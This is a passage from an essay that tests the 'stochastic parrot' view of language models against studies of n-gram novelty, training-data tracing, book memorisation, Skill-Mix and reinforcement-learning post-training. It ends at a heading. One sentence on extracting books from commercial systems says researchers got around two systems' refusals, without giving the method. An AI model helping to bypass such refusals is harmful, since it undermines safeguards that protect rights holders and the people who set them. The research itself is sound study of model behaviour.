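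The 2020 paper is also hard to fit into this account, because it presents "three plus five equals" as a problem that no pure language model can solve, which is a prediction on any reading. Bender could fairly answer that the paper did not contain the phrase "stochastic parrot", and that one can drop the appendix without dropping the description. But the 2021 paper also relied on test results, so better results could weaken the description. Bowman objects that some of this evidence came from test sets that other programs had filtered to make them hard, and that a low score on such a set is weak evidence about a model's real ability.

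A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates claims about what models can do from decisions about which systems deserve to count as users of language, and thinks sceptics have moved from the first to the second as models improved. This is only half right for Bender. The 2020 paper already contained, alongside her predictions, a definition of meaning that settles in advance whether models count as users of language. She no longer makes the predictions but still uses the definition.

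Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the 2021 paper with Bender, Gebru and one other colleague, defends the phrase differently. In a March 2026 essay, she says that "AI systems" are not stochastic parrots and applies the term only to language models, which are one part of such systems. This is a large concession, since most people now use language models inside products that can also search the web or run code. She also recommends the phrase as a protection against "anthropomorphic traps", the habit of taking human-sounding text as a sign of a human-like mind. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* agrees that this habit is a problem but doubts that Mitchell and her co-authors coined the phrase to combat it.

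Mitchell describes the mechanism more specifically than Bender does. She holds that models parrot short spans of text according to how probable they are as continuations. Anyone with access to the training data can search it for those spans and measure how much of a model's output they cover at each length.

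## Searching the training text for what models write

When a model's training text is public, anyone can test Mitchell's statement that language models parrot short spans of text. This involves splitting the model's output into sequences of n words, called n-grams, and searching the training text for each one. The output's n-gram novelty is the share of its n-grams that never occur in the training text.

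Suppose the training text has only two sentences, "The cat sat on the mat" and "The dog slept on the old sofa", and a model writes "The cat slept on the old sofa". The new sentence has six bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words. Only "cat slept" does not occur in the training text, so the novelty at n = 2 is 1/6, or 17%. The sentence also has three 5-grams. "Slept on the old sofa" occurs in the training text, but "the cat slept on the" and "cat slept on the old" don't, so the novelty at n = 5 is 2/3, or 67%.

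At n = 7 the novelty is 100%, even though the sentence only joins the start of one training sentence to the end of the other. High novelty at a large n therefore doesn't refute the copying claim by itself, but it does limit how long the copied pieces can be. If a model joined copied pieces of L words each, only the n-grams that crossed a join could be novel, and these make up at most about (n − 1)/L of the total. With pieces of 50 words, no more than about 8% of 5-grams could be novel.

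The numbers also need a human baseline, because people reuse phrases all the time.

### RAVEN and the small models of 2021

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for four models in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, using a set of analyses called RAVEN. Three of the models were small networks of different designs, all trained on Wikitext-103, which contains 103 million words of Wikipedia articles. The fourth was GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers gave each model 1,000 openings from documents outside its training set, had it write about 1,000 words after each, and compared the results with the documents' actual continuations.

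Short word sequences were novel less often in the models' text than in human text. On Wikitext-103, 2% to 3% of the models' bigrams were novel, compared with 6% in the human text. For trigrams, it was 17% to 22% for the models and 31% for the human text. Most sequences of five or more words were novel for every model, and sequences longer than six words were novel more often in the models' text than in the human text.

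These results count against the strict copying claim. Each join between copied pieces can create at most four novel 5-grams, so if more than half of the 5-grams are novel, the copied pieces must average fewer than eight words. The models also produced new sentence structures. About 74% of the sentences from Transformer-XL, one of the Wikitext models, had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had, compared with 76% for the human text.

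GPT-2 made up words, such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness", and 96% of its new words were well formed, compared with 99% in the human text. It also wrote "LHAWs" after a prompt containing the abbreviation "LHAW", which never occurred in the training text, so it cannot have copied the plural. McCoy and colleagues think the best explanation is that the model added a suffix to an unfamiliar stem. GPT-2 was worse at giving its new words a sensible meaning. It described a device as weighing "1,240-lb" and gave the equivalent as 735 kg, when the correct figure is about 562 kg.

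The same models sometimes copied long passages, and several GPT-2 passages of more than 1,000 words appeared in full in its training text. McCoy and colleagues call copying 100 words or more "supercopying" and suspect that repetition in the training text causes it. Wikitext-103 has 159 articles on individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and many of their sentences are nearly interchangeable. One 100-word passage that all three Wikitext models reproduced occurs 56 times in the training text.

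Random nonsense would score very highly for novelty, so novel text is not necessarily good. When McCoy and colleagues changed the sampling settings to make the models' text more novel, its quality fell, at least by the rough automatic measure they used.

### Pythia and a different result

These models are old, and their training texts were tiny by later standards. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*. They studied Pythia, eight base models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an open collection of 334 billion tokens from web pages, books, code and emails. To search it, they wrote Rusty-DAWG, a program that takes no longer to search a large collection than a small one.

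Their results for short and long sequences were both the reverse of RAVEN's.

| | McCoy and colleagues, Wikitext-103 models | Merrill and colleagues, Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Novel bigrams, model | 2% to 3% | 8% |
| Novel bigrams, human text | 6% | 5% |
| Longer sequences | Model more novel than people above n = 6 | Model less novel than people above n = 4 |
| Human text used | Test set from the same source as the training text | Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected |
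| Choice of next token | Only from the 40 most probable | From all tokens |

The disagreement about long sequences comes mainly from the choice of human text. Merrill and colleagues first used the same kind of baseline as RAVEN, documents set aside from the Pile, and found Pythia's text more novel than human text at every length. But those documents overlapped heavily with the training text. A quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with it, 13.6% shared a run of 100, and 2.4% appeared in it in full. This overlap made human writing seem less novel than it is. In a comparison with human text written after the Pile's cutoff date, 98% of the human 10-grams were novel, against 93% of Pythia's. RAVEN's human text may well have had the same flaw, since the Boat Race articles show how repetitive Wikitext-103 is.

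Merrill and colleagues suggest that the results for short sequences may differ because the models and training sets differ in size. The method of choosing each next token probably matters too. RAVEN's models could pick only from the 40 most probable words, which rules out many unusual pairs, while Pythia could pick any token. In the Pythia experiments, restricting the choice always reduced novelty. When the software always took the most probable token, the share of 10-grams that were novel fell from 93% to 69%.

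Larger Pythia models copied more. For each token, the researchers measured the longest run of text that ended there and also occurred in the Pile. This run averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest model, 6.2 for the largest and 4.7 for the human text. In word choice, these results contradict some people's view that models parrot less as they get larger. They don't show whether larger models also became better at using familiar words in new ways.

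Some of the gap between Pythia and the human baseline at long lengths may come from the kind of document Pythia was writing. Many of the long copies were software licences and standard lines of code. One 64-token extract from the Apache licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Programmers also paste that licence word for word, but seldom in Reddit posts or scientific papers.

Even so, the strict copying claim fails for Pythia too, because a text in which 93% of 10-grams are new cannot consist of long stored passages. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Pythia model takes up roughly 24 gigabytes, about 2% of the size of the Pile, so most of the Pile would not fit in it even with very good compression. The claim could still hold for pieces of five or six tokens, but by that measure people also recombine text, in pieces almost as long.

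### Predicting the next word by counting

The word-statistics claim allows a model to write new sequences, as long as counts of short sequences explain how it chooses each word. Nguyen (2024) tested a similar claim in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*. He trained a small transformer on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a larger one on Wikipedia. He then measured how often a simple counting rule picked the same next token as the model.

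Each of Nguyen's rules takes up to seven preceding tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows that exact phrase in the training text. Another counts what follows "the", then any word, then "dog". A rule's probability for a next token t is the number of times its pattern is followed by t, divided by the number of times the pattern is followed by any token.

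For each token, Nguyen looked at the model's prediction and then picked whichever of 378 rules came closest to it. The chosen rule agreed with the model's top choice for 79% of tokens in the children's stories and 68% in Wikipedia. Because he picked the rules after seeing the predictions, these figures don't prove that models are mostly n-gram counters. A single fixed rule finds the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens that occurs in the training text and predicts whatever usually follows it. That rule agreed with the model for only 56.7% of tokens in the stories and 43.9% in Wikipedia.

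The higher figures aren't pure luck either. As Nguyen allowed longer rules, the best rule came closer to the model's whole set of probabilities as well as its top choice, which wouldn't happen with a collection of arbitrary rules. He calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation. To explain the predictions, someone would have to say in advance which rule the model will follow and why. How the model selects a rule may be most of what is interesting about its predictions, and a critic who says that models stitch words together "according to probabilistic information" needs to explain that selection.

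The remainder, 21% of tokens in the stories and 32% in Wikipedia, shows that these models use something that the seven-token counts leave out, but not what it is. It could be as simple as a character's name from the start of a story, which no rule would capture and which takes hardly any reasoning to remember. Still, the remainder isn't negligible, because a 20-token sentence with 21% disagreement contains about four tokens that no rule predicts. Nguyen also found that the models moved towards the simplest rules early in training and away from them later, while they kept getting closer to the longer ones. He thinks the leading models of 2024 already went well beyond such rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

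*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the arbitrary seven-token limit. Its program finds the longest ending of the text so far that also occurs in the training text, then predicts the next token from what followed in those places. It finds these endings quickly with a suffix array, an alphabetical index of every position in the training text, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. The largest index covered 5 trillion tokens.

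With the Pile as its source and overlapping documents removed, this method gave the actual next token of human text a probability above 50% in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for an ordinary 5-gram model. The figure rose above 75% when the matching run was at least 15 tokens long. So a good deal of ordinary writing is predictable from exact matches. In 2024, Liu and colleagues also improved the predictions of Llama-2 70B, a strong neural model from Meta, by combining it with this method.

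Infini-gram is also the nearest thing anyone has built to the machine that the parrot phrase describes. It has no training beyond the index, and it continues text only with what appears in the indexed text. If language models did only that, infini-gram ought to write about as well as they do. Liu and colleagues report that it is good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, such as continuing "educated at Trinity" with "College", but not very good at recalling facts. When they used it to write whole texts in preliminary experiments, it sometimes predicted totally irrelevant tokens, which led the text astray. They conclude that even infini-gram combined with a neural model is not ready to replace the neural model for writing.

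Counts still affect what neural models predict. Merrill and colleagues found that Pythia predicted the last token of a sequence better if the whole sequence had occurred in training, and better still if it had occurred often. But *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that when the probabilities in an n-gram table are arbitrary, transformers learn them less well than simple counting methods do. If transformers mainly stored such tables, they would presumably learn them better.

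### Which documents lie behind an answer

In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, describe a public tool built on the infini-gram index. The institute publishes both its OLMo models and their training text, so the tool can search trillions of tokens of training data for whatever a model has just written. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool splits the output into tokens, finds the longest match in the training text from the start of each word, trims the matches so that they don't break words, and discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

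In one example, a model writes a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. The tool finds a match for "Her career took off when she won the 1988" in the training text, and the next match begins "Eurovision Song Contest with the song". It's hard to tell whether these matches support the claim that models only recombine their training text. The model has plainly reused phrases, but a human writer who knew the same facts might well have used them too.

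*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to measure copying in OLMo-2-32B, a newer model than Pythia, as it judged moral questions in several languages. The overlap with the training text was low in every language. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The last figure is weak evidence that the model doesn't copy its judgments, because a decision is presumably far shorter than the reasoning before it and could contain few of the matching tokens in any case. The low overall overlap is more useful, and it agrees with the earlier studies that long verbatim runs make up little of what a model normally writes.

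Exact search can also miss real copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code whose variables had been renamed. It did well with very short extracts, because few of them contained a changed name. With extracts longer than 15 tokens, every new name broke the match, leaving only short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method at ranking the true source near the top.

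A different approach ignores the wording and estimates how much each training document affected an answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) took it in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Ideally one would delete a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changed. That would be far too expensive for millions of documents, so they used influence functions, which estimate the effect from the finished model:

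influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x, θ) for its prediction penalty on document x, and f for the log-probability of the answer. The gradient ∇L(x, θ) describes how training on the document affects the parameters. H is a matrix of second derivatives, and multiplying by its inverse adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. The term ∇f(θ) converts the resulting shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. The calculation is heavily approximated, but the researchers tested it by removing high-scoring documents from a smaller dataset and retraining. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

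They applied the method to two versions of Cohere's Command R model, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each version answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points. For each question, the researchers ranked 5 million training documents by influence and looked for the answer in the top 500.

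| | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The documents that most influenced the reasoning answers tended to contain methods. Code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope was in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too, even when the numbers differed, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

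The retrieval claim looks about right for facts. Nobody can work out the height of Everest from first principles, so a model has to have read it somewhere. The claim looks wrong for the reasoning questions, where Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from documents containing similar reasoning. This fits the known-ideas claim very well, since the models didn't invent the slope formula.

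Ruis and colleagues searched a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training text, and they acknowledge that the documents that mattered for reasoning might have been outside it. They think this unlikely, partly because answers to some of the reasoning steps were in the sample but had little influence. In one check, they found answers to such steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions. But they found a complete answer for only one of the 20, so for many questions there may have been no full answer to rank highly, which makes the 7.4% and 0% less striking. The questions were also easy, of types that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and the study left out post-training. The researchers also say that models can still retrieve answers to problems that occur often enough in their data.

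### Whole books from memory

The best evidence for the copying claim comes from researchers who try to make models reproduce their training text. They usually give a model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. More recent work has tried to extract entire books.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 and later models had memorised some popular books about ten times as thoroughly as the researchers' worst-case estimates. This surprised the researchers, so they tried to reconstruct a book from a single short prompt and succeeded with Llama 3.1 70B. *Memorization* (2025) also extracted books from Llama models, and linked how well a model remembers a book to the book's popularity, and so to how many copies are likely to be in the training text. This is the same effect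 as RAVEN's Boat Race example, on a much larger scale.

Such experiments are easier with Llama because its parameters are public. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried four commercial systems in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025 they gave each system the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Two systems complied, and the researchers had to get around refusals from the other two. They counted only passages that matched the book almost word for word, each with at least 100 matching words, and divided the total by the length of the book.

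At best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. The longest stretch, from Gemini, was 9,070 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost completely. Chance can't explain matches like these, because even a model with an 80% chance of guessing each word of a novel would get 100 in a row right only about twice in ten billion attempts.

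These are the most striking cases, however. Ahmed and colleagues chose mostly books that Llama was already known to have memorized well, and generally report the run that recovered the most text. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. They warn against ranking the four systems by these figures, because the settings differed.

The results show that models retain some of their training text, contrary to the defence sometimes made that they keep only general patterns. Some books are in the parameters, in the sense that the right prompt will make the model reproduce them nearly intact. The copying claim is much stronger, since it holds that a model's output in general consists of such passages. A model's ability to recite a book when prompted is not evidence for that. Testing it requires looking at ordinary output, where nobody has asked the model to recite. Long copies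 do occur there, but they make up a small share of the text.

### New words, old ideas and closed data

A search for matching words can't settle whether a model has said anything new. "The cat dozed on an ancient couch" means almost the same as the earlier example about the old sofa, but shares only the phrase "the cat" with it. Ruis and colleagues found that the training documents that influenced a model's answer to an English question sometimes gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese. A search for the model's English words would miss these documents, so a translated sentence could count as entirely novel.

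Familiar wording can also express a new idea. Merrill and colleagues suggest that novelty of wording sets an upper limit on novelty of meaning, because a repeated sequence normally repeats its meaning. That's reasonable for long sequences but not for short ones, since an original argument can be made entirely of common word pairs. Tests of whether a model can combine skills in new ways, or find a new mathematical idea, therefore have to examine the content.

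The most serious practical obstacle is getting access to the training text. McCoy and colleagues studied GPT-2 because it was the largest model whose training data they could get, and OpenAI had to provide the data. Pythia and OLMo are open by design, but they have never been the most capable models of their time. Outsiders cannot search the training text of most leading systems, so Ahmed and colleagues had to infer its contents from the models' output. A long exact match is very good evidence that a passage was in the training text, but failing to extract a passage doesn't show that it was absent. Outsiders can therefore demonstrate copying in closed models, but to demonstrate anything else they need problems whose answers could not have been in the training text.

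## Combining skills in ways the training text does not contain

If a task has far more versions than a model's finite training text could cover, and the model handles versions picked at random, it can't have taken most of its answers from that text. This counting argument works even when outsiders can't search the training text. Unlike a search for new word sequences, it also tests the content of what a model writes.

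### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour of typed conversation without thinking. Its programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance.

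He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Logically, then, no transcript could rule out that a lookup table produced it.

But the table would be far too large to build. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Even two sentences would give 10³⁰ possibilities, too many for all the computers on Earth to store. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is a fair reply to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation, but the retrieval claim is about real machines with a limited number of parameters. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*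 (2015), rejects Block's argument, saying that no memorizing machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers.

Block also points out that programmers could shrink the machine by storing conversations with the same opening as branches of one tree and adding some conversational tricks. A critic can likewise suggest that a language model stores a moderate number of examples and has some tricks for adapting them. To test this, researchers need a task that has more versions than the training text covers and that simple tricks can't solve.

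### Why a text predictor might learn to combine skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) gave a reason to expect that models would learn combinations of skills they had never seen. They picture language as a network that links each short text to every skill a reader needs to understand it. In one of their examples, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader has to work out that "they" means the councilmen, which takes skill with pronouns and knowledge of permits and demonstrations. They assume that each text requires a random set of skills. They measure a model's competence at a skill by how often it correctly answers questions about texts that require that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills by how often it correctly answers questions about texts that require both.

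Part of a model's prediction error is unavoidable because most sentences could continue in several ways. According to the scaling laws that Arora and Goyal use, the rest of the error falls by about half when the model and its training text both grow tenfold. They assume that the model's wrong answers about texts fall at the same rate.

Now suppose we join the texts in pairs. The model makes a mistake on a pair at most twice as often as on a single text, so once its error rate has halved, it does at least as well on pairs as it did on single texts. These longer texts require random pairs of skills, and Arora and Goyal use the mathematics of random networks to show that the model's guaranteed competence at pairs of skills now equals its earlier guaranteed competence at single skills. Another tenfold increase gives the same result for sets of four skills, and a third gives it for sets of eight.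 With 10,000 skills there are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ sets of eight, and a training text of 10¹³ tokens can contain examples of only a tiny fraction of them.

The theory's weakest assumption is that texts mix skills at random, because real writers use some combinations often. The theory also predicts competence only on text of the same kind as the training text, and it concerns answering questions about a text, which may be easier than writing one.

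### The Skill-Mix test

In *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), Arora and several colleagues then tested whether models could write such combinations. They listed 101 language skills that Wikipedia covers and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping. The skills include metaphor, red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). For each task, they drew k skills and one topic at random. They gave the model a definition and an example of each skill, and asked it to write a text on the topic that showed all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences, so that it could not give every skill its own sentence.

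In one task, the topic was duelling and the four skills were metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and statistical syllogism, which is an argument from what is usually true to a particular case. GPT-4 wrote a boast by a duellist. He calls the fight a "dance with steel" and says his victory is as certain as an object's fall to the ground. He says that he is nimble, like most duellists of his reputation, and that only uneven ground could make him lose. The text had four sentences instead of three, but GPT-4 corrected this when the researchers asked it to check. The researchers tried some four-skill tasks themselves and took more than seven minutes on average for each.

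A text could earn one point for each skill, and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the required length. GPT-4 graded every text three times, and the majority decided each point. Each model wrote three texts for each combination, and only the best result counted. In a stricter version, a text earned no point for a skill it mentioned by name, and the researchers left out 17 skills that are common in ordinary writing. The table shows the share of combinations for which each model earned full marks.

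| Model and version | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, strict | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, strict | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, strict | 22% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

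Some models that ranked above Llama 2 70B Chat on a popular public leaderboard scored lower than it on this test. Yu and colleagues suspect that the developers had trained those models on material similar to the leaderboard's tests.

### Counting the combinations

There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five skills from a list of 100 (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96, divided by 120). With 100 topics, that makes about 7.5 billion different tasks. Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, an open training set of 1.2 trillion tokens, has up to 50 billion sentences. By count alone, 50 billion sentences would be enough to cover every task six times.

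We also need to know how often the skills occur. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 look for skills and topics in thousands of three-sentence extracts from RedPajama. With the common skills removed, they estimated that the average skill appears in at most 1.44% of extracts and the average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently of each other, the expected number of extracts that contain a particular combination is at most

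pₛᵏ × pₜ × L

on average, where pₛ is the frequency of a skill, pₜ is the frequency of a topic and L is the number of sentences. For k = 5 this gives 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰, or about 0.07. The same formula gives about 5 for k = 4 and 0.001 for k = 6. So the training text probably contains a typical four-skill combination several times, but it contains at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones.

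A model that succeeded with every combination it had seen and failed with all others would score at most 7% at k = 5. GPT-4 scored 12% in the strict version, so at least five in every twelve of its successes must have used new combinations. At k = 6, where it scored 8%, nearly all of its successes must have done so. Yu and colleagues claim only that more than a third were new. They conclude that GPT-4 goes beyond "stochastic parrot" behaviour, by which they mean that it correctly uses combinations of skills and topics that were not in its training text. They found no similar evidence for any other model.

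### Weak points in the count and the grading

The evidence at k = 5 is weak. The strict scores appear to come from the original 100 combinations, minus those with a common skill. That would leave about 39 combinations at k = 5, so GPT-4's 12% would be about five successful texts. A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed on five or more of 40 texts about 13% of the time. At k = 6, GPT-4 would have succeeded on two or three of about 32 texts, but a model with a true rate of 0.1% would almost never succeed on even two.

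The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills. Fallacies and rhetorical devices probably cluster in texts such as logic textbooks and columns about bad arguments. The extracts also had only three sentences, while the models could write four at k = 5 and five at k = 6, and longer passages have room for more skills. If the frequencies rise in proportion to length, the expected numbers become about 0.4 at k = 5 and 0.035 at k = 6. GPT-4's score would then be too low to show that it made new combinations at k = 5, but still high enough at k = 6. But RedPajama is only a substitute for GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published. If the real text were ten times as large, the argument would fail at k = 6 too.

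The calculation therefore doesn't guarantee what Yu and colleagues say it does. It is still good evidence, because it assumes the imaginary parrot perfectly remembers any combination that occurs even once in 50 billion sentences. Real models mostly memorise text they have seen many times, as the experiments with extracting books showed, so a realistic parrot would do far worse than the imaginary one.

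The grading is harder to defend. GPT-4 graded its own texts, and Yu and colleagues noticed that model graders favour models from their own family. At k = 3, Llama 2 gave full marks to Llama 2 7B Chat for 33% of combinations and to Mistral 7B for 17%, while GPT-4 gave both of them 0%. Five people who work on language models also graded five of GPT-4's texts. They disagreed with each other about as much as their average differed from GPT-4's grades, but they were stricter about whether a text made sense. Model graders usually awarded that point more than 90% of the time, and full marks require it, so human graders would probably have given full marks to fewer texts.

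The choice of skills limits what can be concluded from even a perfect score. Yu and colleagues left out skills that combine poorly with others, and many of the skills they kept can be shown in a single clause. Much of the task is writing such clauses about sewing or duelling and fitting them together. A critic could also say that a text with four of the six skills is a close enough match, and by the formula above, the training text should contain dozens of those for a typical task. But a model that finds one and adds two more skills while keeping the text coherent is doing more than retrieval. Skill-Mix is evidence against the strict retrieval claim and against the copying claim, which would need a stored passage for each combination, but not against the known-ideas claim, because GPT-4's training text certainly covered metaphors and syllogisms.

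### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

All the models tested in Skill-Mix had been through post-training. They may have learned to combine skills then, or post-training may only have brought out an ability the base model already had. The same question applies to later reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on math and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

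Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. (This k has nothing to do with the number of skills in Skill-Mix.) If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

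pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt per problem but lower it when it gets many. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 1%, while the trained model solves them on 90% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average score is 45% and the base model's is about 10%. With 256 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the trained model's average is 50% and the base model's is 96%.

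Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematical benchmark. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. They also found that the base models could already produce the kinds of solution that the trained models wrote. They conclude that this training makes correct solutions more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the learning model could solve.

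A model given many attempts can also get an answer right by guessing. The answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the AIME problems that the models seldom got right. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on five of the six they could judge, and the trained model on four of six. They saw a similar pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. The main base models, Qwen2.5, may also have seen the 2024 AIME problems in training, since they came out more than six months after the competition.

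This result supports critics who say that rewards only make existing behaviors more frequent. But it doesn't support the claim that the base model only recombines its training text. If a base model can solve competition problems, it learned to do so in pretraining, and we still need to explain how.

It is also unclear when an ability counts as "already present" in the base model. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1,024 attempts, so Yue and colleagues' method would probably detect the ability. It would solve a problem with thirty such steps only about once in a billion attempts. If training raised the success rate to 98% per step, the model would solve the thirty-step problem 55% of the time. It would then solve a problem that the base model could not solve in practice, without having learned any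 new kind of step. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution. Their finding holds for the problems they tested but might not hold for much longer ones.

### Learning to compute f(g(x))

A cleaner experiment needs skills that the model could not have combined before. Yuan and colleagues ran one in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using artificial functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, then g turns "cat" into "catt", and f(g("cat")) is "ttac". After the model had learned the functions separately, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems that combined two functions. The model could then compute combinations that had not occurred in training, including some of more than two functions. Next-token training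 on the same data did not produce this ability.

Retrieval is a poor explanation because the tested combinations were not in the training data. The model seems to have learned a general procedure of applying the inner function and then applying the outer one to the result.

*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that the procedure doesn't always appear, and describes its results as "in tension with" those of Yuan and colleagues. Its model had to solve chains of small calculations, in which each result is used in the next calculation. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations improved the model's results substantially if it had already seen some chains of two. If it had seen none, the same training brought no improvement, although the model could do every calculation separately. This may be because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and a model that has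 never linked two calculations may never complete a chain of three. The model of Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, practised on combinations of two.

Practice with combinations also helped in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that a model needed the answer to one to solve the other. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on these pairs solved 69% of problems made of three parts, compared with 40% when trained on the original single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, though practicing those skills separately may not prepare a model to combine them.

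But a longer chain may only test whether a model can keep going. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tried to separate length from structure using Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They sorted the solutions by shape. For example, (a + b) × (c + d) is balanced, while a − (b − (c − d)) is "right-heavy" because its operations must be done from right to left. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than in training and used shapes they had not seen in training. They learned the balanced shapes first and remained unreliable on right-heavy ones. If the models had only learned to write longer solutions, there would be no obvious reason for one shape to be so much harder than another of the same depth.

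The dispute with Yue and colleagues is unresolved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on problems that get harder in stages can enable a model to do things its base model could not. Whoever is right, none of these experiments counts against the known-ideas claim. For example, the model that Yuan and colleagues trained had already learned every function it combined.

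*OMEGA* (2025) comes closer to testing that claim, using mathematical problems in categories based on Margaret Boden's kinds of creativity. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often solved more than 69% of the problems for each skill, but they almost always failed when a problem needed both. On problems that required a different strategy from the one they had practised, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Supporters of the known-ideas claim would expect that last result, but it is weak evidence for the claim, because a model that never happens to try the right strategy gets no reward for it. The training would therefore fail even if the model were capable of using that strategy.

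## Familiar problems with changed names, numbers or rules

A researcher can test the retrieval claim more directly by taking a problem that a model can already solve, changing the names, the numbers or one of the rules without making the problem harder in principle, and giving it to the model again. If the model solved the original only because its training text contained similar problems, it should fail to solve the new version.

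### What size of drop would count

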